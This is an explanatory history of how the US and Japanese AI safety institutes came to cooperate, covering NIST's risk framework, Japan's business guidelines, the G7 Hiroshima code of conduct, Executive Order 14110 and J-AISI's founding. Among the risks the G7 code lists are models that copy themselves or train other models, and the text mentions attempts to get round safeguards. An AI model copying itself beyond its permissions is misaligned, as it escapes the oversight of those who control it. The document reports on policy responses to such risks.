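# How the US and Japanese AI safety institutes began to cooperate, 2023–2024

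## Voluntary AI rules in the United States and Japan before 2023

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies how to test AI systems for safety and helps write guidance about them. The United States announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in November 2023, and Japan launched the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024. That April, during Prime Minister Kishida Fumio's visit to Washington, the two governments promised that their institutes would work together. Neither institute is a regulator, and their main joint product was a comparison of two sets of voluntary guidance for companies, one American and one Japanese. Judging the value of that comparison requires knowing where the guidance came from and what a company does to follow it.

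### The American framework

The US AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST develops measurements, standards and test tools that companies use to make products of reliable quality. *米国におけるAI政策最新動向調査* (2024), a survey of American AI policy by Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), classes NIST as non-regulatory, meaning that its notices do not have the force of law. IPA houses J-AISI.

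Congress ordered the main American framework on AI risk in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The framework was meant to help organisations that build or use AI, so NIST did not need enforcement powers to write it. By IPA's account, NIST had already launched a research programme on trustworthy AI in 2018 and drawn up a plan for federal work on AI standards in 2019, and it had voluntary frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy to use as models. There may also be a commercial motive. The chief technology officer of an American AI company told IPA's researchers that the US government wants to define AI safety before anyone else does and hopes that other countries will adopt the definition. This is one person's view, given later, but it would explain some of the American interest in foreign frameworks.

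The result, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), came out in January 2023 after a formal request for information, three workshops and two public drafts. Its first half is about what makes an AI system trustworthy. NIST names seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable: the system does the job its makers intend, and keeps doing it
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
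- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events
- accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system, and someone answers for its results
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means
- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's control over their data and identity
- fair, with harmful bias managed

The first of these is a precondition for the rest, since a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy in any other way. The others can conflict with each other. For example, techniques that protect privacy may reduce accuracy when data are scarce. NIST leaves each organisation to resolve such conflicts openly and according to its own values.

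The second half describes what an organisation does, grouped into four functions. Govern covers responsibilities, policies and culture. Map covers working out what a system is for and whom it might hurt. Measure covers testing, and Manage covers decisions about the risks found in testing. Each function is divided into categories and numbered subcategories, with 72 subcategories in total. Each subcategory describes an outcome but does not prescribe a method. NIST says the list is not a checklist, and a company may choose the parts it wants.

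NIST suggests a "hiring profile" as one way to adapt its framework to a particular use. A similar case appears in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (Iino, 2024), a set of slides on Japan's later business guidelines by an official at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). In that case, a company trains a model on old application forms and its recruiters' decisions about them, and recruiters then consult the model when they screen new applicants. If the old recruiters favoured men, the model can learn to favour men too. Iino's list of known harms includes an IT company's hiring system that discriminated against women.

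Under Measure 2.11, the subcategory for this worry, the company evaluates fairness and bias, as it identified them under Map, and documents the results. It first writes down the tool's purpose, its users and the laws that apply under Map 1.1, and estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm under Map 5.1. Under Measure 1.1 it picks a metric. For example, it might pick the share of applicants the tool recommends, and find that among people with similar qualifications the tool recommends 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women. Once the company records those figures, it has done what Measure 2.11 describes.

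NIST prescribes no level of tolerable risk, so the company decides whether 30 against 18 is tolerable. It sets its own risk tolerance under Map 1.5, within any legal limits. Under Manage 1.1 it decides whether to go ahead with the tool, and under Manage 1.3 it plans a response, which can be to accept the risk. NIST does write that development and deployment should cease where a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance where severe harm is already occurring, but the company decides that too. A company could therefore document everything properly and still use a tool that recommends far fewer women. The framework would then give outsiders a record of the company's decisions, provided that the company chose to show it.

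NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to a notice above the online *Executive Summary* (2023), but had not replaced the text as of August 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Govern 3, which covers workforce diversity, is an obvious candidate for change. Anyone who has built a table on the 2023 subcategory numbers may have to redo parts of it.

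### Japan's ministries and their guidelines

Japan also relied on non-binding guidance, but it came from several offices. The Cabinet Office, which works across the ministries, set out general principles. METI, which is responsible for industry, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for communications, each wrote its own guidelines.

Iino's timeline begins with MIC's guidelines on developing AI, issued in July 2017. The Cabinet Office followed in March 2019 with its principles for a human-centred AI society, which are based on human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. MIC added guidelines on using AI in August 2019. METI's governance guidelines, in their January 2022 version, covered how a company puts the principles into practice. A firm that built and used its own AI hiring tool would have had to read three sets of guidelines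 from two ministries, as well as the principles. The two ministries merged the three sets into the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024.

Iino explains that the government chose guidance over a statute because it wants to support voluntary action by companies, match the effort to the size and likelihood of the risk, and keep revising the text. These reasons concern the merged text but fit the older ones fairly well. Japanese officials call the underlying idea agile governance, in which an organisation analyses its risks, sets goals, and designs, runs and evaluates its controls before starting again. Ministries can reissue a guideline more easily than a parliament can amend a law, which matters when the technology changes every few months. Data-protection law, intellectual-property law and sector-specific rules still apply to AI, so the firm with the hiring tool must handle its applicants'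 data lawfully.

In both countries, the guidance is weak because no ministry can make a company follow it, and the companies that are most careless with their products have the least reason to follow it voluntarily.

### What a crosswalk can show

A crosswalk is a table that matches the terms or provisions of one framework to those of another. The first draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), released in March, contained a small one comparing NIST's terms with those of the OECD, a US executive order and the EU's proposed AI Act. When NIST released the second draft in August, it invited outsiders to contribute more crosswalks. In one of the later US–Japan crosswalks, NIST lists for each topic the relevant AI RMF subcategories, the sections of the Japanese guidelines that Japan identified as covering it, and notes on how the two differ. The matching therefore depends partly on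 Japan's reading of its own guidelines.

Such tables are meant to improve interoperability, the degree to which work done to follow one country's framework also counts towards following the other's. Our imaginary company has tested its hiring tool for bias and written up the results. If it opens an office in Osaka, its staff will need to know whether they can reuse the write-up. They can use a crosswalk to find the relevant Japanese section, which saves time, perhaps a lot of it for a small company.

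Documents on AI risk can use the same term with different meanings, as two versions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework show. The first draft, released in March 2022, called a model reliable if it consistently generated the same results, within acceptable statistical error. The final text, released in January 2023, defined reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A hiring model that gives the same bad answer every day is reliable under the first definition but not the second. A comparison of the two texts' headings alone would miss this difference.

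The fairness provisions of Japan's business guidelines advise companies to consider bringing in human judgement at suitable moments instead of letting the AI decide alone. NIST's AI RMF covers human oversight in Map 3.5, separately from fairness, which is in Measure 2.11. A reader who compared only the fairness provisions would wrongly conclude that the AI RMF omits human oversight.

A regulator or court eventually decides whether a company has complied with binding rules. Nobody has that role for the two voluntary texts, and in the first draft NIST warned against using the AI RMF to certify an AI system at all. Interoperability between the texts therefore depends on whether customers, partners and the company's own managers accept the same evidence for both. A crosswalk may make that more likely, but it is not evidence that any company follows either text.

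### Japanese comments on the 2022 drafts

Japanese experts were trying to bring the American text closer to international practice well before either institute existed. On 28 April 2022, Roy Sugimura sent NIST a letter about the first draft, titled *Response to NIST Request for Public Comment*. Sugimura headed Japan's mirror committee, which prepares the country's contribution to SC42, the AI standards group within the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. An employee of the electronics company NEC led the drafting, and other contributors came from NEC, Oracle Japan and a graduate school, so the letter was as much an industry view as an official one. It contained four main requests.

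The clearest change in the AI RMF was in its vocabulary. Sugimura asked for terms as compatible as possible with ISO and IEC standards, and for clear definitions of AI and of an AI system. In the first draft, NIST had defined AI as "algorithmic processes that learn from data in an automated or semi-automated manner". By August, NIST was instead defining an AI system as a machine-based system that, for given objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It adapted this wording from the OECD and ISO/IEC 22989, and the final text takes several other definitions, including that of reliability, from ISO documents. Sugimura had also named six ISO/IEC standards and asked whether NIST might refer to them in future. The final text cites none of them, though four were still drafts that April.

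A second request was for more material on stakeholders in the Govern function, without creating an excessive burden or barriers to entry. NIST also changed the text here. In the first draft, the fifth Govern category dealt with diversity, inclusion, accessibility and cultural considerations. In the final version, it deals with "robust engagement with relevant AI actors", and its two subcategories cover collecting feedback from outside the development team and building that feedback into the system. But Chris McClean, of the consultancy Avanade, had complained that neither of the original subcategories had much to do with the category's stated focus on diversity, so NIST had more than one reason to rewrite it. NIST also added the word "pro-innovation" to the framework's stated aims, but this is little evidence that it acted on the concern about burden.

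Sugimura got less of what the letter requested on bias. The letter objected that NIST discussed bias without going into how to measure it, offered Japan's help, and suggested verifying the process where measurement fails. The first draft had put bias in a single subcategory with accuracy, privacy, safety and several other topics. The final text covers fairness and bias in Measure 2.11, and Measure 1.1 has organisations document whatever they cannot measure. The final text still has no metric for bias, but NIST concedes there that experts do not agree on robust ways to measure AI risk, so perhaps nobody could have met this request in nine months.

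The remaining request was to distinguish between organisational management, executive governance, AI governance and AI management. NIST added a passage on what governing authorities, senior leaders and managers each do, but it did not define the four terms. The final text moved towards the Japanese position on two of the four points and part of the way on the other two. It is unclear whether the letter prompted these changes, because NIST credits workshops and public comments without singling out any commenter.

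The second comment came on 29 September 2022 from a research group at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), where Sugimura also worked. AIST's *Comments on the second draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) is barely a page long. NIST's Playbook, a companion collection of suggested actions, then covered only Govern and Map, and the group hoped to comment on the Measure and Manage parts before they were published. It also wanted "some rough harmonization" between the actions suggested in guidance from different parts of the world, because otherwise companies would struggle to deploy their products globally. It offered its own handbook, AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022), as a possible source and invited American comments on it in return.

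NIST completed the Playbook, which now covers all four functions, but it had planned to do so before AIST wrote. On harmonization, NIST promises in the final AI RMF to keep aligning the framework with international standards, guidelines and practices, a promise missing from the matching paragraph of the second draft. Again, many commenters could have prompted the change. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists at least eight under the letter A alone. The final AI RMF does not cite AIST's guideline. Japanese officials were readier to combine the two countries' guidance. In Iino's slides, a sample page from the annex to the 2024 business guidelines gives advice on training data, and its two references are a later edition of AIST's guideline and NIST's Playbook.

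## The Hiroshima AI Process, May to December 2023

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and so set the agenda for Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, as well as the European Union, which also took part. It used this role to start the Hiroshima AI Process, a negotiation on advanced AI that ran from May to December. The G7 cannot pass laws, so the results were again voluntary, but this time American and Japanese officials had to agree on one text. Much of its wording also appears in promises that American companies made to the White House that July.

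### From Takasaki to the October texts

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they planned further talks on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and suggested governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation as topics. Three weeks later the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and told their officials to set up the Hiroshima AI Process and report back by the end of the year, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *G7 summit calls for international AI standards*. The officials were to work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), as Gulf Today reported in *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had issued principles on AI in 2019, and GPAI runs practical projects.

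Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, analysed the spring texts in CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI* and found the G7 more worried about AI spreading harmful content than about risks inherent in the technology, such as unpredictable behaviour. By October the emphasis had changed. The code of conduct includes three risks that the ministers had not named as topics in April: help with making weapons, help with hacking, and models that copy themselves. All three were in the White House commitments of July.

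G7 ministers met again online on 7 September, endorsed ten draft principles and promised a code for developers. On 13 October the G7 released draft principles for comment, and the European Commission opened a survey on them that closed a week later, as the law firm Covington (2023) noted. On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). President Biden signed an executive order on AI the same day, and the British government opened its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park two days later.

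The principles changed a little between September and October. Negotiators added an eleventh, on training data, personal data and intellectual property, which the ministers had said they were still considering. They also added incident reporting to a principle that had covered only information sharing. They became more cautious about standards. The September draft had companies advance "alignment with internationally recognized technical standards", while the October text had them adopt international standards "where appropriate".

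### What a developer does under the code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for organisations that build "the most advanced AI systems". The G7 set no threshold of computing power or ability, so each company decides for itself whether the code applies to it. The code lists eleven actions, whose headings repeat the eleven principles, and gives details under each heading.

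Most of the detail is about testing. Under action 1, a developer tests its system at several points before release, in a secure environment, using its own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system do harm. The developer documents the tests, keeps track of the data and decisions behind the system, and reduces the risks it finds. The G7 lists the risks to look for: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; control of physical systems and critical infrastructure; models that copy themselves or train other models; bias and breaches of privacy; threats to democratic values; and chain reactions that could affect a whole city or sector.

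Suppose a developer asks biologists to test whether its new chatbot would help a beginner obtain a dangerous virus, and they find that it gives some useful help. The developer trains the chatbot to refuse such questions, tests it again and finds that a determined user can still get a little. Under the code, the developer should make sure that the system does not pose "unreasonable risks", but the G7 does not define how much help is unreasonable. One company could cancel the release, another could go ahead, and both could say they had followed action 1. The AI RMF does not define an acceptable level of risk either.

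Under action 2, the developer watches for flaws and misuse after release and keeps records of reported incidents. The G7 also encourages it to reward outsiders who report problems. Under action 4, the developer shares information about dangerous abilities, security risks and attempts to get round safeguards with other companies and, "as appropriate", with public authorities. The G7 does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name an office to receive the report.

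Under Action 3, the developer publishes a report with each significant new release, covering what the system can and cannot do, which uses are suitable, and the results of safety tests. Under Action 5, it also discloses its policies for managing risk.

Action 6, on security, is more concrete. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under Action 6, the developer therefore stores the weights securely, limits who can reach them, sets up a programme to detect theft by its own staff and regularly reviews its security measures. There is no auditor, though one could check most of these measures.

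Under action 7, on content authentication, developers mark their systems' output so that people can tell AI made it. A developer might embed a watermark, a hidden signal in an image or text, and release a tool that detects it. The mark should identify the model or service but need not identify the user. The G7 qualifies all of this with "where technically feasible", an important qualification for text because users can often remove a watermark by rewording the passage.

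Under action 10, companies help write international technical standards and use them where appropriate, including standards for testing methods, watermarks, cybersecurity and public reporting. Under action 11, they manage the quality of their training data and protect personal data and copyrighted material. Under the remaining two actions, they prioritize research on reducing risks (8) and systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education (9), though it is unclear what would breach action 9.

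### Overlap with the White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The full July text (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023) overlaps with the code on nearly every subject, often in the same words.

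| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Mostly generative models more powerful than any then released | "Most advanced" systems, with no threshold |
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | The same, plus nuclear |
| Self-copying | Models that copy themselves | The same, plus models that train other models |
| Rewards for finding flaws | Bounties, contests or prizes | The same three examples |
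| Theft by staff | A programme to detect insider threats | The same, in nearly identical words |
| Marking AI content | Audio and images; identifies the service, not the user | AI-generated content in general; the same rule on identification |
| Shared safety standards | Gives the AI RMF as an example | Names no national framework |
| Copyright | Not covered | Appropriate safeguards |

The passage on hacking is the clearest case. In July the companies agreed to test for hacking skills while bearing in mind that such skills have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The code repeats this qualification word for word, which two groups of drafters would not have done independently.

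The American government was open about the connection. In the July text, the White House promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The United States later "internationalized and expanded on" the commitments through the G7, according to *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust*, which appears to be an American government text. Inflection, one of the companies that made the commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on them and extended them beyond the United States.

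But on 31 May Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, had announced that the EU and the United States were drafting a voluntary code to propose jointly to the G7 (Covington, *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI code of conduct*, 2023). This was seven weeks before the White House commitments, so some of the shared wording may have started in the transatlantic draft. The G7 code also refers to a system's "placement on the market", a term of EU product law that is not in the White House text, which suggests, but does not prove, a European contribution.

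Japan clearly supplied the occasion and the deadline, but its influence on the wording is harder to find. According to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House consulted 20 governments, including Japan's, about the July commitments and said it wanted them to support Japan's work in the G7. Japanese officials could therefore have influenced the American text before it reached the G7, but nothing public shows which sentences they wrote.

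The most interesting change for the two countries' later work is that the code does not name the American risk management framework. In July the companies promised to join a forum for developing and adopting shared safety standards, "such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework". The parallel sentence in the code gives no example, and under action 5 a developer simply applies "a risk management framework". Naming NIST's framework would have given it special status in six other countries. Since the code does not name it, a Japanese developer could use Japanese guidance instead.

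### The December framework

On 1 December the G7 digital ministers endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which has four parts: an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, the guiding principles, the code of conduct, and a set of joint projects. The main addition was a version of the principles for all "AI actors". The October texts were for developers, while this version also covers companies that provide or use AI systems that others have built.

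The eleven existing principles apply to these actors "when and as relevant and appropriate", and the ministers acknowledged that only developers can carry out some elements. For example, if the company with the hiring tool had built it on a language model rented from an American developer, it could not guard the model's weights, because it would not have them. It could still check the old application forms it feeds in, watch for recruiters misusing the tool and tell the developer about flaws. The ministers also added a twelfth principle, under which AI actors improve their own and others' understanding of AI and share information about new risks. For the hiring company, this would mostly mean training its recruiters. Japan's ministries later included the principles in their AI Guidelines for Business, through which the G7 text could reach ordinary Japanese companies.

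The ministers also agreed on a work plan for 2024, when Italy would hold the presidency. They would seek support from governments outside the G7, set up a website listing the organisations that had committed to the code, and develop a proposal for monitoring whether those organisations followed it.

### Interoperability without institutes

On mapping AI frameworks, the G7 came fairly close to calling for the kind of cooperation that the United States and Japan began in 2024. In the April declaration, the ministers stressed interoperability between national frameworks while accepting that policies "may vary across G7 members". They also praised the OECD for "mapping the commonalities and differences between trustworthy AI frameworks" and said they intended to support such work. A crosswalk between the AI RMF and the Japanese guidelines is a mapping of this kind. But the ministers had the OECD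 in mind to do it, and they did not ask any two members to compare their frameworks directly.

The G7 ministers' more detailed action plan, an annex to the declaration, was mostly about standards and discussion. The ministers promised to help more people take part in writing international AI standards and to hold a workshop on risk-management frameworks, auditing and possible certification schemes. They also wanted suggestions for supporting small companies that operate in several countries. Supporting such companies is a large part of the case for a crosswalk, but the plan does not include bilateral comparisons or new government bodies.

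The later texts let each government choose its own method. In September the ministers wrote that members could apply the principles through laws, voluntary commitments or a mixture, and the code has a similar clause. In December they repeated the April sentence on interoperability almost word for word. They also listed joint initiatives they planned to deepen: an arrangement on AI between the United States and the EU, and a partnership on AI for development between the United States, Britain and Canada. The list, which they called non-exhaustive, included no US–Japan project.

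The December framework does not mention any safety institute either, although the United States had announced its own a month before. J-AISI's slides about its founding, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2024), begin their timeline with Kishida's proposal of the Hiroshima process in May 2023. That order of events is right, and the process probably made it easier for Japan to justify an institute with international duties, but it did not require Japan to create one. The G7 texts allowed for institutes and bilateral mappings, and the two governments chose to pursue both.

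Habuka's analysis of the spring texts helps explain why such mappings would be useful. All the members had agreed that AI policy should be "risk-based", but they meant different things by it. In the EU's AI Act, lawmakers sort systems into categories largely by purpose, while under the AI RMF a company estimates the probability and size of the harm from each system. A hiring tool would generally be high-risk in the EU because of its purpose, but it might count as a modest risk under the AI RMF if the company had tested it thoroughly and found little bias. Habuka also doubted that technical standards alone would solve the problem, because a company can meet an international standard and still face conflicting national rules if lawmakers have not taken the standard into account.

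### What the code was worth

Defenders of the process point to how quickly governments with very different laws agreed. The EU was finishing a binding statute, the AI Act, while Japan, Britain and the United States relied mainly on guidance and rules for particular sectors. The December ministers called their framework the first successful international one of its kind. In the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024), the AI researcher Matsuo Yutaka stressed that it had taken only seven months, and that speed matters because the technology moves so fast. Legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. The Commission described the code as complementing the EU's binding rules in *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023). Verdict reported that its vice-president Věra Jourová called the code a bridge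 until regulation was in place.

Some observers doubted that the governments had agreed on much. *The G7 AI Guidelines: Long On Good Intentions, Short On Detail And Substance*, from the consultancy Forrester, described the texts as an incremental addition to the OECD's 2019 principles. In *The Illusion of International Consensus*, Schildkraut and Millar (2024), two lawyers at Arnold & Porter, warned companies planning their compliance programmes not to assume that a shared code meant the same rules applied in every country.

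The chatbot example supports the sceptics. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* had already identified the problem in the White House commitments, in which companies promised to red-team their models but did not say how the results would affect release decisions. The G7 went slightly further, writing that organisations should not deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, and that red-teaming should help establish whether a model is fit to leave development. But it did not specify any test result that should stop a release, or anyone outside the company who could object.

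Later research gives the defenders only limited support. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) compared AI regulation across the G7 with the code and found a high degree of interoperability. This helps companies that want one set of internal policies for several countries. But the finding is unsurprising, because seven governments and the EU wrote the code so that none of them would have to change its laws. A company can follow the code alongside either an ambitious national law or a weak one.

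CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024) argued that the G7 would have to elaborate the code substantially by February 2025 for the EU to treat following it as evidence of compliance with European rules on general-purpose models. The October text was evidently too general for that. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* described turning principles into workable standards as a continuing difficulty, and gave the AI RMF and Japan's business guidelines as two national attempts to do so. On this view, the 2024 comparison of those two texts addressed the practical problem more directly than the code did.

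The G7 followed up its promise on monitoring in 2024, under Italy's presidency, by asking the OECD to develop a way of tracking voluntary adoption of the code. The result was a reporting framework, as the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* explains. Companies describe their own practices in a public report. By December 2025, 24 organisations in eight countries had published one, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the organisers of a University of Tokyo workshop held to help companies write them. Japan had the most participating companies, and J-AISI was one of the workshop's official supporters.

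Governments have joined more readily than companies. By March 2026, 66 countries were taking part, but companies from only eight had published reports by December 2025. Participants agreed an action plan for 2026 at a meeting in Tokyo that March, which Terakawa's *Understanding the Hiroshima AI Process* describes as a move from setting principles to putting them into practice. It is unclear how much the code changed practice at Google or OpenAI, which had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would report publicly on significant new models. No Japanese company had made that promise, so the Japanese reports are the best evidence that the code led any company to disclose more.

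## The founding of the two institutes, November 2023 to February 2024

Under the G7 code, developers of advanced AI were to test their systems before release, but the G7 did not explain how to run the tests or judge the results. Between November 2023 and February 2024, the United States, Britain and Japan each founded a government institute to study those questions. A year later, the American and Japanese institutes had roughly the same number of staff, but what those staff could do differed greatly, which limited the institutes' cooperation from the start.

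### The American executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. NIST's main tasks are in section 4.1 of the text in the Federal Register (2023). NIST had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to do the following:

- write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI
- write a companion to its guidance on secure software, covering generative AI and the most powerful general-purpose models
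- begin work on guidance and benchmarks for measuring what AI systems can do, especially in areas such as hacking and biology, where they could cause harm
- write guidelines that developers could follow when red-teaming their models
- help to provide environments for testing

The executive order gave NIST a lot of work for nine months. IPA's survey of American policy lists further tasks for NIST elsewhere in the order, including specifications for screening purchases of synthetic DNA and guidelines on privacy protection.

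Biden put the duties on companies in a separate section from these tasks, under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly, large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. Until the department set its own threshold, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to describe how they protected the training process and the model's weights, and report the results of their red-teaming.

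If the developer whose chatbot gave beginners some help with a dangerous virus had trained it above the threshold, the developer would have had to report that finding to the Commerce Department, along with whatever it did to reduce the help. The G7, by contrast, had named no office to receive such a report. The developer would not have had to let the government test the chatbot, and no result would automatically have stopped the release.

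In section 11, Biden told the Commerce Department to lead work on AI standards with "key international allies and partners". The department had 270 days to write a plan that followed the principles of the AI RMF and could cover subjects such as terminology and risk management. The section names no country and contains no instruction to persuade allies to found institutes. But comparing the AI RMF with Japan's guidelines fits the section's instructions closely, so American officials had a reason to start that work before Japan had an institute.

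The order was a fragile foundation because all its tasks depended on funding from Congress and any later president could cancel it. President Trump did so in January 2025, and AGORA's entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists the order as defunct.

### The Bletchley Park summit

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AISI that same day, 1 November, in a press release, *At the Direction of President Biden*. NIST would run the new institute, which would evaluate the most advanced models, develop standards for testing them and for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers. Most of these tasks were already in the order, although Biden had not mentioned an institute there. The department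 also promised that the US AISI would work with similar institutes in allied and partner nations, but it named only the British one.

Britain launched that institute the next day by making permanent its Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that had spent four months learning to evaluate advanced models. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first job was to prepare to test the powerful models that companies expected to release in 2024. It would also have priority access to a £300 million network of supercomputers. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts the two institutes as one of the summit's major tangible outcomes.

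Kishida took part in the AI Safety Summit online on 2 November (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Japan, nine other countries, the EU and ten companies backed a statement on testing, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in public bodies able to test AI. They also planned to develop shared methods, exchange staff and collaborate on research.

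The statement roughly divided the work between governments. Each accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders tested the frontier models developed in its own country, and would share the results, where safe, with countries where companies would deploy those models. American companies had built most of the leading models, so the United States would oversee most of the tests and Japan would mainly receive results. A government that receives a report on, say, a model's ability to help with biological weapons needs people who can tell whether the tests were any good. This is a fair argument for a safety institute in a country that does not lead in building models, although Kishida did not make it in public.

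Japan did not announce an institute at Bletchley, but its government welcomed the British one and said it looked forward to working with Britain and others on AI safety. Singapore agreed a testing partnership with the British institute during the summit.

### Why Japan followed

Kishida's own party pressed for a Japanese institute. On 14 December 2023 the digital policy headquarters of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published an urgent proposal, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023). The party praised the government's work on the Hiroshima AI Process but argued that other countries were already looking beyond rule-making. It cited the British and American institutes, Biden's order and guidelines on secure AI development from agencies in 18 countries. It wanted the government to quickly found a cross-ministry institute with experts in national security, cybersecurity and AI. The institute would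 work closely with its American and British counterparts, write standards, do research and train specialists.

Kishida announced the institute a week later, on 21 December, in closing remarks to the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts who advise the government. According to the minutes of the council's seventh meeting, he said that international awareness of AI safety was growing and that Britain and the United States had created bodies to research it. He said Japan therefore needed a body that could work with them, study methods of evaluating AI safety and help write standards. He aimed to set it up around January 2024. The meeting lasted 25 minutes, and the summary of the experts' remarks contains no discussion of a safety institute, so the government had probably already decided to create one.

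Japan seems to have founded its institute mainly because two close partners, Britain and the United States, had just done so. Kishida and the LDP both pointed to those two countries, and neither cited an accident in Japan or a particular model that worried them. A second motive was probably to keep the influence Japan had gained by leading the G7 process. In his video message to the AI Seoul Summit (2024), Kishida described the safety summits and the Hiroshima process as complementary, and argued that international discussion of AI safety was essential to getting companies to carry out the G7 code. It would have been hard for Japan to lead on the code while staying out of the discussion on testing.

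No public evidence shows that the American or British government asked Japan to found an institute. Kishida, the LDP and the ministry that announced the launch mentioned no request, and the American order and the Commerce Department's announcement contain none. The closest thing to outside encouragement was a British offer at Bletchley to help other countries develop their own testing capability, which was not specific to Japan. American or British officials may have asked privately. But Kishida did not need a request to see that Japan would have no obvious counterpart to the new institutes, and he made his announcement seven weeks after Bletchley, which is about as fast as governments make such decisions.

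### J-AISI's duties and structure

The launch came slightly later than Kishida had planned, on 14 February 2024. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) gives the institute three main duties:

1. research on criteria and standards for evaluating AI safety
2. study of methods for carrying out the evaluations
3. collaboration with related institutes abroad, such as those in the United States and Britain

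METI marked the list as provisional, but the same three duties appear in J-AISI's *AIの戦略を支えるAIセーフティ* (2024), a presentation from that November. The first duty concerns what to check. For the chatbot, J-AISI might decide that evaluators should look at whether it gives out dangerous information. The second concerns how to check it, so J-AISI might advise on who should do the testing, at what stage and with which tools. Under the third, J-AISI would try to reach answers similar to the US AISI's, so that a developer did not face two incompatible sets of advice.

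J-AISI also collects information about AI safety from Japanese companies and universities and passes it on. Its staff survey what others have done, write guidance and bring people together, but they do no research and development of their own. A slide in J-AISI's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* states that "AISI is not an R&D organization."

Control over J-AISI is spread over three levels. At the top is a council of ten ministries and agencies and five affiliated bodies, which sets government policy for the institute. The Cabinet Office runs the council and planned to call it together two or three times a year. The ten include METI and MIC, which wrote the business guidelines, but also the Ministry of Defense, the National Police Agency and the National Security Secretariat. The five are IPA and four research bodies:

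- AIST, whose researchers had commented on the AI RMF in 2022
- the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology
- the National Institute of Informatics
- RIKEN, a large research institute for the natural sciences

(METI's launch notice had nine ministries and four agencies. METI counted the Cabinet Secretariat once, where the council counts two of its offices separately, so RIKEN was the only real addition.)

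J-AISI's director chairs a steering committee below the council. The committee planned to meet monthly, with officials from the ministries and the affiliated bodies. It discusses J-AISI's operations and reports its plans and results to the council. A secretariat within IPA does the daily work and has five teams, for strategy, frameworks, technology, security and standards. The framework team compares Japanese guidance with foreign frameworks, and the technology team studies red-teaming. If the technology team wanted to run a test with a foreign institute, it might therefore need the agreement of officials responsible for industry, policing and defence, none of whom work for J-AISI.

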